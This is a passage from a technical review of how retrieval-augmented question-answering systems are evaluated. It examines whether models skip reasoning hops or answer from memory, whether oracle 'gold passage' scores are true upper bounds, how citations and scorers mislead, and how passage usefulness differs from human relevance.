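Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model skips reasoning steps by asking it each two-hop question along with the two single-hop questions that make it up. They used the generator from the 2020 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, trained it on both kinds of question from the ComplexWebQuestions dataset, and gave it the pseudo-gold context described earlier.

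The reader got 58.7% of the first-hop questions, 65.1% of the second-hop questions and 60.3% of the combined questions right by exact match. A reader that needed both component answers could not score above 58.7% on the combined questions. If its errors on the two hops were unrelated, it would score 0.587 × 0.651, or about 38%.

The reader answered 88% of combined questions correctly when it got both component questions right, and 75% when it got only the second one right. In one case, it wrongly named the Indianapolis Colts as the winner of the 2006 NFC championship, an American football title. But when asked for the winning team's stadium, it correctly answered CenturyLink Field, the home of the Seattle Seahawks.

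Legitimate reasoning can also produce this pattern. Many first-hop questions have several answers, and the reader got credit only if it listed them all and added nothing else. For example, one question asks which teams Reggie Bush was on in 2011, and the reference answer is the Miami Dolphins and the New Orleans Saints. The combined question asks only for the one that had won Super Bowl XLIV. A reader that names only the Saints fails the first-hop question but can still answer the combined one by reasoning correctly.

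The scores by question type suggest that this matters a lot:

| Type of question | First hop | Second hop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (the second hop asks about the first answer) | 76.2% | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Conjunction (the second hop adds a condition) | 25.1% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Superlative (the second hop picks the largest, smallest and so on) | 13.3% | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| Comparative (the second hop compares with a given value) | 17.7% | 35.3% | 26.5% |

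On composition questions, the combined score is slightly below the second-hop score and well below the first-hop score, which is consistent with a reader completing both hops. The surprising overall total comes from the other three question types, where the first hop often requires a list. The 75% figure covers all four types, so the same problem probably inflates it.

The context also made it easy to skip a step, because Jiang and colleagues had retrieved it using the second-hop question, which already names the Seahawks. If the four passages mention only one stadium, the model can answer without identifying which team won.

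Another comparison doesn't use the reference answers, so it avoids the problem of incomplete lists. Jiang and colleagues had the reader give an intermediate answer and a final answer to each combined question. They then had it answer the two hops in turn, with its own first answer inserted into the second question. The intermediate answers from the two methods matched 80% of the time, and the final answers matched 65% of the time. The reader evidently didn't always treat a combined question as a chain of its parts.

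They also tested whether a reader that can answer the parts can automatically combine them. After training on single-hop questions alone, it scored 59.8% and 68.6% on the two hops, slightly better than before, but only 34.0% on combined questions. Adding training questions that joined the two component questions raised the combined score to 53.9%. About 26 points of the original 60.3% therefore depended on practice with two-step questions. That practice transferred badly to HotpotQA, where the fully trained reader got 21.7% of second-hop questions right but only 6.2% of combined ones.

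The low score of 34.0% may partly reflect an unfamiliar format, since combined questions are longer and come with four passages instead of two. The results are still good evidence that this reader often reached the right answer without completing both steps, though they give a much less reliable estimate of how often.

### HotpotQA with one paragraph at a time

*HotpotQA* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that most questions in a sample of 100 needed at least one fact from each of two paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, challenged this with a model that could not combine paragraphs. It used BERT, a Google language model, to read each of the ten supplied paragraphs separately, then took its answer from the one that seemed most likely to contain it. It scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for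 the best system they listed.

People could also answer bridge questions without seeing all the gold paragraphs. On 200 of these questions, graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. Another group, who did not see the gold paragraph that lacked the answer, scored 82.1.

One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. One gold paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the name without looking up the reserve. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what made them answerable:

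- 27 needed both hops
- 35 had distractors too weak to compete, as in the bonobo example
- 26 contained details that a reader could ignore
- 8 asked for a single fact
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The dataset's creators described the facts used in the intended solution, while Min and colleagues asked which facts are enough to find the answer when the reader has only ten paragraphs to choose from. An oracle test with only the gold paragraphs has even fewer competing answers, so the same cue should work at least as well.

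The type of answer a question asks for was a strong cue. When Min and colleagues kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word, their model still scored 52.1 F1. When they replaced the distractors with ones chosen to fool the model, its score on the full questions fell from 67.1 to 46.8. But retraining on similar distractors brought it back to 60.1, so harder distractors are not a lasting fix.

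### Do current models take the same shortcuts?

Later datasets try to make every hop necessary. *MuSiQue* (2021) builds multi-hop questions from single-hop ones, each of which depends on the answer to another. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) used MuSiQue's questions to test whether models rely on memory or surface cues. They had a language model rewrite the gold paragraphs so that the same question led through invented people and places to an invented answer. They then added false chains of evidence that branched off from the true chain at different hops, each ending in a wrong answer of the right type.

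| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs and false chains | 19.3% | 47.7% |
| The question alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false chains are a good test of reliance on surface cues, because a model that picks any answer of the right type would have several candidates. Gemini lost only 3 points to them. The paper's main results give its score in this condition as 44.3%, which would make the loss nearly 7 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, most of Gemini's correct answers did not depend on having only one candidate. Qwen, a much smaller model, lost more than a fifth of its correct answers.

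The 8-point drop from rewriting the paragraphs is harder to interpret. Gemini may have answered some of the original questions from memory, or given remembered answers that contradicted the rewritten text. Any mistakes the language model made while rewriting would also lower the score. The zeros in the last row don't show whether Gemini remembered the real answers, because a model that does still scores zero when the test expects an invented one.

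In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more carefully checked material. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing its names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version consistent, so that casualty figures still added up and events stayed in order. An AI agent drafted the annotations, and fifteen people checked them.

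Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real texts and 92.3% with the fictitious ones. Remembered answers therefore contribute little to its high score, although its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower.

Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these reasoning questions repeated the answer from the real article. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar subjects help models in some way other than simple recall. The low rate is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because an article about an invented space programme is unlikely to prompt a model to recall facts about Apollo. The rate therefore doesn't rule out recall when the real names are present.

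Unlike Jiang and colleagues, neither study compares a model's answers at each hop. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-hop questions with hand-annotated answers to every hop, which could be used for such a test.

### Setting aside what the model can answer alone

The simplest control for memory is to ask every question without passages and set aside the ones the model gets right. Fu (2026) did this in *Beyond Linear Context* with 234 four-option questions about detective novels and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered 94 questions correctly (40%) from the question and options alone. With passages from Fu's best retrieval method, it answered 126 correctly (54%), including only 60 of the 140 it had missed without passages (43%).

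Subtraction also removes lucky guesses. If the model knew k answers and guessed among four options on the rest, then

k + (234 − k)/4 = 94

which gives k of about 47. By that estimate, half of the 94 successes were luck. The reader got 28 of the 94 wrong once it had passages, which is easier to understand if it had been guessing. On the remaining 140 questions, guessing alone would still score 25%, so 43% overstates how many it answered by reading.

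A closed-book test, which asks the question without the passage, is best for showing how much of a score memory or guessing could explain. It doesn't prove how the model reached an answer when it had the passage. The model may have used the passage even if it can also answer without it, and a model that fails the closed-book test may still draw on memory, since names in the passage may prompt it to recall something it couldn't produce from the question alone.

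Screening also has to be repeated for every new reader model, because training data keeps growing. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo news quizzes from 2022 to 2024 without any articles. The model did better on the older questions, and its accuracy dropped sharply for news from about March 2023. Screening questions once against one model, as the DeR² annotators did, offers limited protection against another model's memory.

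### Making the passage contradict memory

When a passage contradicts what the model remembers, the model's answer shows which one it followed. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by replacing the answer wherever it appeared in a gold passage. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

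They counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M = p(original answer) / [p(original answer) + p(substitute answer)]

For T5 trained on Natural Questions, the ratio M was 29.5% on questions from its training set but only 1.5% on test questions whose answers had not appeared in training. M rose with model size, from under 15% on the training questions for the version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for the version with 11 billion.

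The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither the original nor the substitute. A reader that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30% has a ratio of 0.20/0.70, or 29%, although it followed the passage only half the time. Such answers were common. A reader that could only copy text from the passage had a ratio near zero but still gave one at least 15% of the time.

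Some of those failures come from the altered text. People found the intended answer 82% of the time in the altered passages and 91% of the time in the originals. Swapping a name also leaves the rest of the passage describing the original person or place. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) cites this incoherence as a possible reason models disregard such passages.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, avoided the problem by giving models one plain sentence that stated a wrong answer, such as a false claim about who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models were less likely to follow the false sentence on well-known subjects.

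The prompt had an even larger effect. The five models tested followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. A contradiction test therefore helps interpret an oracle score only if both use the same prompt.

A model that follows the altered passage shows that it can rely on the text over its memory. That doesn't prove that it used the original passage, where the text and its memory agreed and either could have produced the answer. Repeating one sentence also doesn't require any reasoning. CRiT-QA's rewritten chains are a harder test because the model has to follow several altered facts in sequence.

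### Removing evidence the answer needs

If a model still answers correctly after the experimenter removes a passage that should be necessary, that answer did not depend on the passage. Checking whether the answer appears in the remaining text helps explain the success. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) does this for 34 correct answers to multi-hop questions for which a system had retrieved only part of the evidence. In 26 cases, the system could have taken a shortcut through a single passage. For example, it named the film *Planet Terror* after retrieving only one of the three facts it needed, because the title was in the retrieved text. In the other 8 cases, the answer appeared nowhere in the text, so the paper attributes it to memory.

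An experimenter can also edit a passage so that it still contains the answer but no longer supports it, which deliberately recreates the coincidental-match problem in pseudo-gold passages. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which readers mostly still gave the likely name despite the edits.

Glockner and colleagues built a benchmark around missing evidence. They used GPT-4o to invent sequences of news events, write articles about them, and write questions, most of which require two facts. In one condition, the model gets every article available up to the question's date. In others, the researchers leave out the articles containing one of the facts, so the correct response becomes "unanswerable". Because the events are fictional, a model can't fill the gap from memory, as it could with real news.

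They found that models often took shortcuts when key information was missing, and missed small mismatches between the question and the articles. The majority vote of three human annotators matched 94% of the labels in a sample, so some labels may be wrong. The test is still more demanding than an ordinary oracle test, because a reader that answers when both facts are present and declines when either is missing has probably checked for both.

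If a reader gets the question wrong after the removal, that is less informative. It shows that something in the passage had helped, but this may have been just a cue, such as the only name of the right type.

### Asking for citations

Requiring a model to cite a passage for each claim does not reliably show what it used, because a passage can support a claim even if the model never relied on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. A model that already knows the answer may find a passage that supports it and cite that, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

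Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one example, the model first cited the article on Heath Ledger for the claim that Ledger plays the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

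The citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%) on Natural Questions, and for 2.9% to 14.8% on the other three datasets. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model with rewards for correct answers, and these agents showed no improvement. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about 7 points.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control without the added words. In one variant, they added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. This high rate doesn't show that the added words caused the citations, because they had chosen only passages that the model cited without them.

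They interpret the 14% as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but the test does not establish this. When a citation moves, it shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites. However, the altered passage now contains part of the claim, and the model may still have taken its original answer from the Ledger article. A citation that does not move may also be unfaithful, because the model may have answered first and then cited the passage that matched best.

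A citation helps readers check whether the evidence supports an answer, but it is weak evidence of how the model found that answer. Asking for a citation can also lower the oracle score, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B on MultiHop-RAG.

### Comparing the answer's likelihood with and without context

ConSens, a measure from Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, doesn't require the reader to explain anything. It takes the finished answer and calculates how surprising its words are to a language model with and without the context. The measure of surprise is perplexity, calculated here as the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives each word or piece of a word. If P_E is the perplexity with an empty context and P_C the perplexity with the real one, then

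ConSens = 2/(1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r = log(P_E/P_C)

With natural logarithms, the score simplifies to (P_E − P_C)/(P_E + P_C). It is close to 1 if the context makes the answer much more likely, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

In one example, the answer is that David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist. The calculation leaves out words from the question and common words such as "a", because they would be easy to predict with or without context. The remaining words have an average perplexity of about 3,978 without context and 186 with a sentence about Baker's work on proteins. The score is the difference between these two values divided by their sum, which is 3,792/4,164, or 0.91. When the context is instead a sentence describing David Baker as a professional footballer, the score is −0.94.

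Vankov and colleagues tested the measure on 657 questions about biomedical abstracts, each written from two neighbouring sentences. The average score was 0.95 with the full abstract and 0.27 without those two sentences. If we pick one score at random from each condition, the full abstract has the higher one about 93% of the time. The figure was 75% for a method that asks GPT-4 Turbo whether the context supports each point in the answer. But most scores without the two sentences were spread between −0.63 and 1.0, so a high score for a single answer doesn't prove that its evidence was present.

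Vankov and colleagues used probabilities from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to score answers that OpenAI's models had written. A high score therefore means that the context made the answer more predictable to Llama, which doesn't establish that the model that wrote the answer relied on the context. Using that model's own probabilities would test this more directly, but many commercial models don't reveal them.

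A score based on how much the context raises the probability of the answer would measure the context's influence, but it wouldn't distinguish reasoning from copying. A passage that states the answer outright, or contains it by coincidence, could raise the score as much as good evidence does. If the model already assigns a high probability to a famous fact, the context can't raise it much, and the score stays near zero even if the model read the passage carefully.

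### Moving the correct option

In multiple-choice tests, the position of the options is a surface cue that changing the passages will not remove. In one of Fu's oracle tests on the detective novels, the model received every paragraph that annotators had marked as a clue, with the options in their original order. It correctly answered 79% of the questions whose answer was D, but only 22% to 53% of those whose answer was A, B or C.

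A preference for one letter can produce such numbers. Suppose a reader can work out 30% of the answers, and on the rest it picks D 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. It would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70, or 79%, when the answer is D, and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 37%, otherwise. Its overall score would then depend on how often D is the correct answer.

With a prompt designed to remove the effect of position, Fu's oracle scores ranged from 47% to 62% across the four letters. Fu considers these figures more trustworthy. A tester who wants to keep the options in the prompt can ask each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and give credit only if the reader chooses correctly every time.

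## Is the oracle score an upper limit?

Researchers often call the oracle score an upper bound, the best a reader could do with perfect retrieval. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) describes its oracle passages as an "empirical upper bound". Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) call theirs a "theoretical upper bound" in *Thought-Retriever*, but report a system that beats it on three of five tasks.

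Let A(c) be the chance that the scorer accepts the reader's answer to a question when the reader gets context c. The real limit for that question is the largest A(c) among all the contexts the system could supply. The gold context is one of these, so

A(gold) ≤ max A(c)

Strictly, the oracle score is a lower bound on the reader's highest possible score. The two are equal only if the marked evidence is sufficient, no other context gives the reader a better chance of answering correctly, and the scoring is accurate.

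The limit also depends on which contexts are allowed. If any text is allowed, a sentence that states the answer would bring almost every reader close to 100%, but that score would not measure retrieval. A useful limit covers only passages from a given collection, or text that a system could write without knowing the answer.

### Is the marked evidence enough?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't mention the reference answer, so a context that supports a wrong answer can also be sufficient.

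They had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this definition, and its labels agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. Labels based only on whether the context contained the reference answer agreed in 81%.

FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, comes with web pages picked by hand to support the answers. Gemini classified these pages as sufficient for only 77.4% of the questions. When it answered the questions using the pages, it was correct on 89.1% of those with sufficient pages and 41.2% of the rest, or about 78% overall. A search that found sufficient pages for every question might therefore beat this oracle score by up to 11 points, although the questions with insufficient pages may be harder.

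Gemini's labels are less convincing on MuSiQue. It judged the 20 supplied passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, yet it answered 49.5% of those questions correctly. On the 115 cases that people had labelled, it answered only 9.6% correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think models' existing knowledge explains most correct answers given without sufficient context. Another likely reason is that Gemini overlooked multi-hop evidence when it labelled the passages.

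Evidence can also disappear between retrieval and reading. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 7,739 HotpotQA runs in which the search had returned every gold paragraph. In 27% of them, the software cut out the answer when it shortened the text to fit a length limit. Across all the HotpotQA runs, F1 averaged 0.596 when the answer reached the reader and 0.123 when it did not. An oracle test that trims its passages also needs to check that the answer is still in the trimmed text.

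Some answers depend on text elsewhere in the document. *Limitations of Open-Domain Question Answering Benchmarks for Document-level Reasoning* (Kamalloo, Clarke and Rafiei, 2023) gives the example of a question about the year the word "panache" entered English. One paragraph of the Wikipedia article on *Cyrano de Bergerac* credits the play with introducing the word, but the play's date, 1897, is two paragraphs earlier.

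They looked for similar cases among about 17,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. For each question, they measured how much text someone would have to read, starting with the top search result, to reach a listed answer. One of the researchers checked by hand the 325 questions for which searching whole documents did better than searching passages. Only 82 needed evidence from the wider document. Another 138 had wrong or incomplete reference answers, and 105 were ambiguous or had no answer in the collection.

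The 82 questions are less than 0.5% of the total, but the true share may be higher because the comparison counts a passage that contains the answer by coincidence as a success. The method could therefore miss a question like the "panache" one if a search returned only the paragraph with the date. Still, the result suggests that a single passage is usually enough on these three benchmarks.

### Can another text work better?

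A sufficient passage may not be the easiest one to answer from. Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, start from an equation that adds up the probability of an answer a over every possible context c for a question q:

p(a | q) = Σ p(a | q, c) × p(c | q)

An ordinary system restricts this sum to the passages in its collection. This causes "knowledge corpus error", because a better text outside the collection gets no weight, however good the retriever is. The system then restricts the sum further to the first few search results, which causes retrieval error.

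To look for this error, they had GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 rewrite gold passages in June 2023. Each model then answered from the original passages and from both sets of rewrites. The table gives exact match for the first two benchmarks and accuracy for the others.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5: original | GPT-3.5: own rewrite | GPT-3.5: Claude's rewrite | Claude 1: original | Claude 1: GPT's rewrite | Claude 1: own rewrite |
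|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.9% | 39.9% | 44.3% | 18.3% | 21.3% | 35.5% |
| HotpotQA | 36.3% | 38.6% | 43.4% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 54.2% |
| StrategyQA | 54.6% | 56.4% | 70.5% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| QASC | 95.7% | 92.4% | 91.1% | 86.3% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

The paper reports gains of 10–13% on the first three benchmarks, apparently relative to the scores with the original passages. In percentage points, the average gains are 5.7, 4.8 and 8.0. The paper prints 3.1 for Natural Questions, which doesn't match its scores. On QASC, rewriting lowered scores by an average of 7.0 points. The gold text there was already a set of short, clean facts, and the rewrites added material about the wrong answer options.

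Much of the average gain on Natural Questions comes from Claude, whose score rose from 18.3% with the original passages to 35.5%. Without Claude, the average gain is 1.8 points. Claude's original score is low enough to suggest that many of its answers were in a form that exact match counts as wrong.

The rewriting model also saw the question, so it could do some of the reader's reasoning. One question asks whether Bruce Lee was absent from the University of Washington's 1964 graduation ceremony. The gold text mentions that Lee dropped out early that year, and Claude's rewrite answers the question by adding that Lee probably did not attend. The gains therefore reflect extra reasoning as well as better wording.

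The experiment also doesn't show that the better text must come from outside Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues assume that the gold passage is the best one in the collection, but they didn't compare it with other passages. The rewrites raise the limit for a system that summarises its search results before answering, but not for one that only passes on existing text.

Thought-Retriever is a system of that second kind. After answering a question, it saves a short note that combines the question and the answer. It can then retrieve these notes, along with the original text, for later questions. For the oracle, Feng and colleagues gave the same reader the chunks that shared the most wording with the reference answer. Both inputs were limited to 2,000 tokens. The scores measure word overlap with the reference text.

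| Task | Gold chunks | Thought-Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Write the abstract of a paper | 0.278 | 0.290 |
| Write a joint abstract for five papers | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| Write a related-work section | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Government reports | 0.255 | 0.232 |
| News events | 0.245 | 0.238 |

Feng and colleagues argue that notes fit more information into the space available. This is plausible, since 2,000 tokens of original text can cover only a small part of five papers. If so, the gold chunks were insufficient, and the result shows little about whether a reader answers better from notes than from a complete set of evidence.

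The notes may also have had an unfair advantage. Some of the earlier questions came from a model that had seen the paper's title and abstract. If Feng and colleagues used those questions for the abstract-writing tasks, the target text had influenced the system's notes. The differences are small, and the second and third tasks have only 30 cases each. None of the five tasks asks for a short factual answer, so the results are weak evidence about oracle scores in ordinary question answering.

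### Relevance to a person and usefulness to a model

A human annotator marks a passage as relevant if it contains the information needed to answer the question. Its usefulness also depends on the model, which may be able to answer correctly without the passage or may fail to use it.

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, define a passage's usefulness as

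u = r × [1 − P(model declines | question, passage)]

where r is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for an irrelevant one. A relevant passage scores close to 1 if the model readily answers from it. An irrelevant passage scores close to −1 if it tempts the model to answer when it should decline.

They took 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, retrieved 25 passages for each question, and selected the best five by relevance or by usefulness. Both methods selected relevant passages first. They differed in which relevant passages they chose when there were more than five, and in which irrelevant passages they used to fill any remaining places.

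Selecting by usefulness increased the share of correct answers by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points for the six models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and reduced wrong answers by 40–68%. For Llama 3.3 70B, correct answers rose from 78.4% to 80.2%, while wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0% because the model declined to answer more often.

So the five passages that a relevance label would rank highest were not the best five for the model, even though both sets came from the same search. The relevance-based selection still came within two points of the better one on correct answers. The better selection's larger benefit was that it led to fewer wrong answers, which doesn't show up in an oracle score that treats refusals and wrong answers alike.

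When passages were selected by a cruder measure of usefulness, the models answered only 60.5–66.6% of questions correctly, compared with 71.6–78.4% when passages were selected by relevance. The cruder measure rated each passage by how closely the model's answer from that passage alone matched the wording of the reference answer, and it sometimes ranked irrelevant passages above relevant ones. Part of the drop comes from the rule for scoring answers, which counts an answer as correct only if the input contains a relevant passage.

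*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a passage is useful to a model if the model answers wrongly without it and correctly with it. By this test, only about half of the gold passages for Natural Questions and for MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries, were useful to a given model. But no passage can pass the test if the model already answers the question correctly without one, as Qwen3-32B did for 34.5% of the Natural Questions set.

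The useful gold passages also had lower perplexity than the others, so their wording was more predictable to the model. This fits the idea that models read some wordings better than others. It could also mean that the model had seen those facts in training.

A simpler comparison from the same study is better evidence that gold passages are not always the best input. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% with only the gold passages and 89.1% with the top 20 search results added. The extra passages may have supplied evidence missing from the gold ones, since TriviaQA's evidence documents were collected automatically. On Natural Questions, adding the search results lowered the score from 67.3% to 59.9%.

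### When the scorer rejects correct answers

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged the answers of 12 systems to 301 Natural Questions questions by hand. They also used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as an automatic judge. These are four of the systems:

| System | Exact match | InstructGPT as judge | Human judgment |
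|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DPR with its own reader | 45.9% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| EMDR², a jointly trained retriever and reader | 53.2% | 68.4% | 73.1% |

Exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. About half had the same meaning as the reference in different words, and another 15% were either more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960". A fifth answered questions that had several valid answers, not all of which were in the reference. About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. For example, the reference for Mexico's largest ethnic group is "K'iche" but should be "Mestizos".

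These weren't oracle tests, but the same faults inflate the residual error in one. Suppose the scorer rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones. A reader with true accuracy x then gets a score of

x(1 − f) + (1 − x)g

If f is 20% and g is zero, a reader that is right 90% of the time scores 72%. Its residual error appears to be 28% instead of 10%. The scorer's mistakes also shrink the oracle gap:

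measured gap = (1 − f − g) × true gap

If the true retrieved-context score is 60%, the measured score is 48%, so the gap falls from 30 points to 24. This formula assumes that f and g are the same in both conditions. If the reader writes longer answers with the oracle context, exact match may reject more of them, and the oracle score could fall below the retrieved-context score.

Joren and colleagues show how much a model judge can change the measured error rate when the context is sufficient. On MuSiQue questions with sufficient context, 60.1% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers contained the reference string, but a model judge accepted 83.4%, so the apparent error rate fell from 39.9% to 16.6%. In one of their examples, the string check rejected "August 13, 1896" because the reference was "13 August 1896". The string check can also accept wrong answers, such as a reply that contains "the Rings of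 Power" but doesn't answer the question.

Model judges also make mistakes. In the table above, InstructGPT ranked the answers it wrote without examples above those it wrote with examples, while human judges ranked them the other way round. Human judges marked 86 of the answers written without examples as wrong, and 47 of these contained unsupported claims. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 as correct, and GPT-4 accepted nine. Stronger judges may now accept fewer.

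A better judge can't fix a faulty reference, though. In the study of whole-document questions, one question asked how many times the football club PSG had won the Champions League. The reference answer was 46, but the correct number at the time was zero. A judge that grades against this reference will reject the right answer, even if the gold passage supports it.

### Readers trained on noisy passages

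A reader fine-tuned on a retriever's results may do worse than expected with clean passages. It may have learned to choose an answer that several passages repeat, or to rely on the first passage because the retriever puts its best result there. A single gold passage provides neither cue. The oracle score would then partly reflect the reader's unfamiliarity with this kind of input, and the retrieved-context score could match or exceed it. The risk is smaller for a general-purpose model not trained on a particular retriever's output.

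Training passages can differ in quality from test passages even within one dataset. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B for HotpotQA, they avoided the usual training questions because over 88% of them had sufficient context, compared with 44% of the development questions used for testing.

Their results on MuSiQue also show that this kind of training can make a model stop declining to answer. Before fine-tuning, Mistral declined 11.8% of the questions. After training on 2,000 questions with their passages and reference answers, it declined none. Correct answers rose from 28.8% to 31.4%, but wrong ones rose from 59.4% to 68.6%.

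To measure the effect of the mismatch, a tester could train the same reader twice, once on retrieved passages and once on gold ones, and test both versions with the oracle context. If the version trained on gold passages scores higher, the other version's oracle score understates what the reader can do.

### The case for keeping the score

The score can still be useful as a fixed reference when it isn't a maximum. When a tester compares two retrievers using the same oracle score, that score cancels out:

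(O − R₁) − (O − R₂) = R₂ − R₁

An oracle score that is too low therefore can't change which retriever comes out ahead. Gold passages are useful for comparing readers because every reader gets the same text, chosen independently of all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that human gold passages were often second only to passages selected for the particular model, so they make a reasonable common standard.

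*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* uses reference points to interpret scores for long answers. It matches the number of passages and the answer length to those of the oracle, which makes the conditions easier to compare. A human-written summary answers over 90% of the sub-questions, but answers written from the oracle passages had coverage scores of only 64.6 and 61.8. This gap shows that better answers are possible and that the "upper bound" applies only to one generator with one set of passages.

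The distinction matters when someone uses the oracle score to estimate the remaining room for improvement. On FreshQA, the oracle score was about 78%, but Gemini scored 89% when the evidence was sufficient. A developer whose system scored 75% there might expect better retrieval to add no more than 3 points, but the gain could be as high as 14. The ratio (R − C)/(O − C) would be too high for the same reason.

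If the model answers a question correctly with the retrieved passages but not with the oracle context, the oracle context may not have been the best input for that question. Paired results identify these questions, and running the oracle condition a second time shows how many of the differences are just random variation.

### Getting closer to the limit

The simplest remedy is to add neighbouring text to each gold passage. This can supply a missing name or date, but the "panache" example shows that one extra paragraph on each side may not be enough. The article's title and opening paragraph would help in that case. Longer inputs also add distracting text, as DrQA's lower score on whole articles showed, so it is better to test with and without the added text than to assume that more context helps.

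Another approach is to try several contexts, such as the gold passage alone, the passage with its neighbours, and a summary, and keep the best result. If the tester chooses the best context separately for each question, lucky guesses inflate the score. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, but if it guesses independently with each of four contexts and any success counts, it scores

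1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

A fairer method is to find which type of context works best on one set of questions, then use that type for all the questions in another set. This gives a lower score, but a real system could aim for it.

Choosing passages by measured usefulness produces the highest scores, but it is circular in the same way as choosing them by reader loss. Zhang and colleagues labelled a passage useful to Qwen3-32B only if the model had already answered correctly with it. With these passages, the model scored 82.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 73.6% with the human gold passages. Many passages can meet this criterion by chance alone. If each of 20 poor passages has an independent 5% chance of leading to the right answer, at least one will do so 64% of the time.

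Selecting passages with one model and testing another removes most of the circularity. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the models scored lower than with the human gold passages. But the selected passages may have lacked evidence that the tested model needed. If Llama can answer a question unaided, no passage counts as useful to it, so Llama selects none for that question, even if Qwen doesn't know the answer. Labelling a passage useful whenever the model answers correctly with it, even if the model could already answer without it, would avoid this problem.

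Zhang and colleagues also had models select passages without access to the correct answers. Each model did best with passages that a stronger model had selected, rather than those it selected itself. This suggests that, in practice, judging evidence well matters more than tailoring it to one reader. Human labels also remain valuable for training retrievers. In *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrievers trained on a model's usefulness labels matched those trained only on human labels once the training data included 20% of the human-labelled data.

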